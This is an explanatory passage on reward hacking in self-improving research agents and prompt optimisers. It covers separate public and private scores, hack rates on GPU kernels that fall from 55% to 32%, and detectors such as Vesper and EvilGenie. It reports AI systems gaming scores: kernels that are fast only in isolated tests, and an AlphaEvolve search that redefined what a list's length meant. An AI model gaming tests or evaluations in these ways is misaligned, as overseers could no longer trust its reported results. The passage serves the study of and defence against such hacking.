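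Lumer and colleagues suggest scoring each prompt with several independent rewards, so that a trick that raises one is less likely to win. Wahi warns in a theoretical paper that different judges can still share a preference for long answers or familiar phrases, and that a search that keeps running against the same judges can find those shared weaknesses. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* that corrupted feedback can also make an optimised prompt less safe, and that marking untrusted text reduces the effect.

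### Separate scores for the two loops

Another defence is to use different scores for the inner and outer loops. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, did this at the company Weco AI with a system called AIDE². In the inner loop, a research agent edits code to improve a result, such as the accuracy of a trained model, and sees a public score as it works. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's own code and keeps a new version only if its finished solutions do better on private data that the research agent never sees. Every version gets the same budget, so none can win by using a larger one.

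The loop selects on the private score, so a rewrite gains no advantage by only making the research agent better at exploiting the public score. About a quarter of the scored rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current version on the public score, so selecting on that score would have led to different choices. These rewrites were not necessarily hacks, since both scores are noisy and some rejected versions fell short by less than the variation between runs.

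In the main run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites over eight days and accepted seven. The outer-loop agent read the private scores of earlier versions, so they served as a validation set and are not proof that the gains generalise. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks, where the final version matched or beat a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years.

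Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking on a different kind of task, writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The agent saw only how fast its kernel ran in an isolated test. The researchers then put the kernel into programs that train neural networks. They counted it as a hack if it was more than 1.02 times as fast as the original in the isolated test but, in training, either crashed or kept less than half of that speedup. They tested 38 pairs of a kernel and a training program, with three runs of each.

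The starting agent hacked on 21 of the pairs (55%), the version accepted at step 47 on 15 (39%), and the final version, from step 85, on 12 (32%). The engineers' own agent hacked on 15 (39%).

Hacking became less common along this line of agents, on a type of task not used to select them. The drop from 21 pairs to 12 is statistically borderline. If the pairs were independent, a gap that large would appear about one time in twenty between agents that hack equally often, but pairs that share a kernel are probably not independent. The final agent's lead of three pairs over the engineers' agent could easily be luck.

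The results do not show that the separate scores caused the drop. Testing that would take a second search in which the outer loop selected on the public score. Srikanth and colleagues did not identify which rewrites lowered the rate. One candidate is a sentence that the outer loop added to every request for code, reminding the model that a hidden test will decide the score and that it should prefer robust solutions. If that sentence lowered the rate, and survived because it helped on the private data, then the separate scores contributed to the drop indirectly.

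The definition also includes accidental hacks, such as a kernel that happens to suit the test input but slows down elsewhere. An agent that rarely beats the 1.02 threshold has few chances to hack. The hack rate alone is not enough to tell whether the later agents' kernels made training faster.

One accepted change also affected the private scoring. A patch in the final agent's code stopped a scoring script from dropping all its test cases whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. But the repair also shows that the optimiser's code could change the private score, and the loop would have kept a change that exploited the evaluation just as readily if it had raised that score.

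### Looking for hacks during the search

Some systems search for hacks directly. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), evolves programs to solve algorithmic problems. After a candidate has a score, a separate agent reads its code and decides whether the code solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Vesper does not build on any candidate that the agent flags. Without this check, one hack with an inflated score could become the parent of most later candidates.

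A detector that screens candidate prompts for hacks must be very reliable, because the search selects the highest scorer. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates contain different hacks, each of which scores higher than any honest solution, and the detector independently catches each hack with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and a hack then wins. Wrongly flagging an honest candidate does much less harm, because the search has many others. A detector inside the loop should therefore catch as many hacks as possible, even if it raises more false alarms.

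*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs with language models. Before each run, a critique agent compared their scoring function with a list of known hacks. It was good at finding the common ones, but hacks still often emerged once the search began. In one case, the system defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant.

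Other groups have tried using the detector's findings to choose between versions. *Bad Genius* (2026) describes HackProbe, which looks for reward hacking while an agent improves itself, then reselects the harness based on what it finds. It also describes HarnessCompass, whose fixed gate admits only changes that are not specific to one task. Like PROCTOR's reviewer, such a gate must distinguish general rules from task-specific ones.

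How well detectors work depends on what they look for. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems on which models can cheat, compares hidden tests, LLM judges, a check for edited test files and human review. It found that the best choice depends on whether the aim is to limit the errors that hacking causes or to find every hack. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines examples from eleven public datasets to test whether a detector that works on one source of hacks also works on others. This is harder for a detector inside a loop, because the search favours hacks that the detector misses.
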